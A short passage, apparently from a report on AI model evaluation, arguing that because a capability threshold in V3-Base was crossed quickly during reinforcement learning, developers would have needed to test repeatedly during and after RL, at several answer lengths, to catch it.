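Even so, the speed affects when developers should test a model. A developer who tested V3-Base after pretraining and then waited for the next pretrained model would have missed the entire crossing. To catch it, they would have had to repeat the test during RL and at its end, at several answer lengths.
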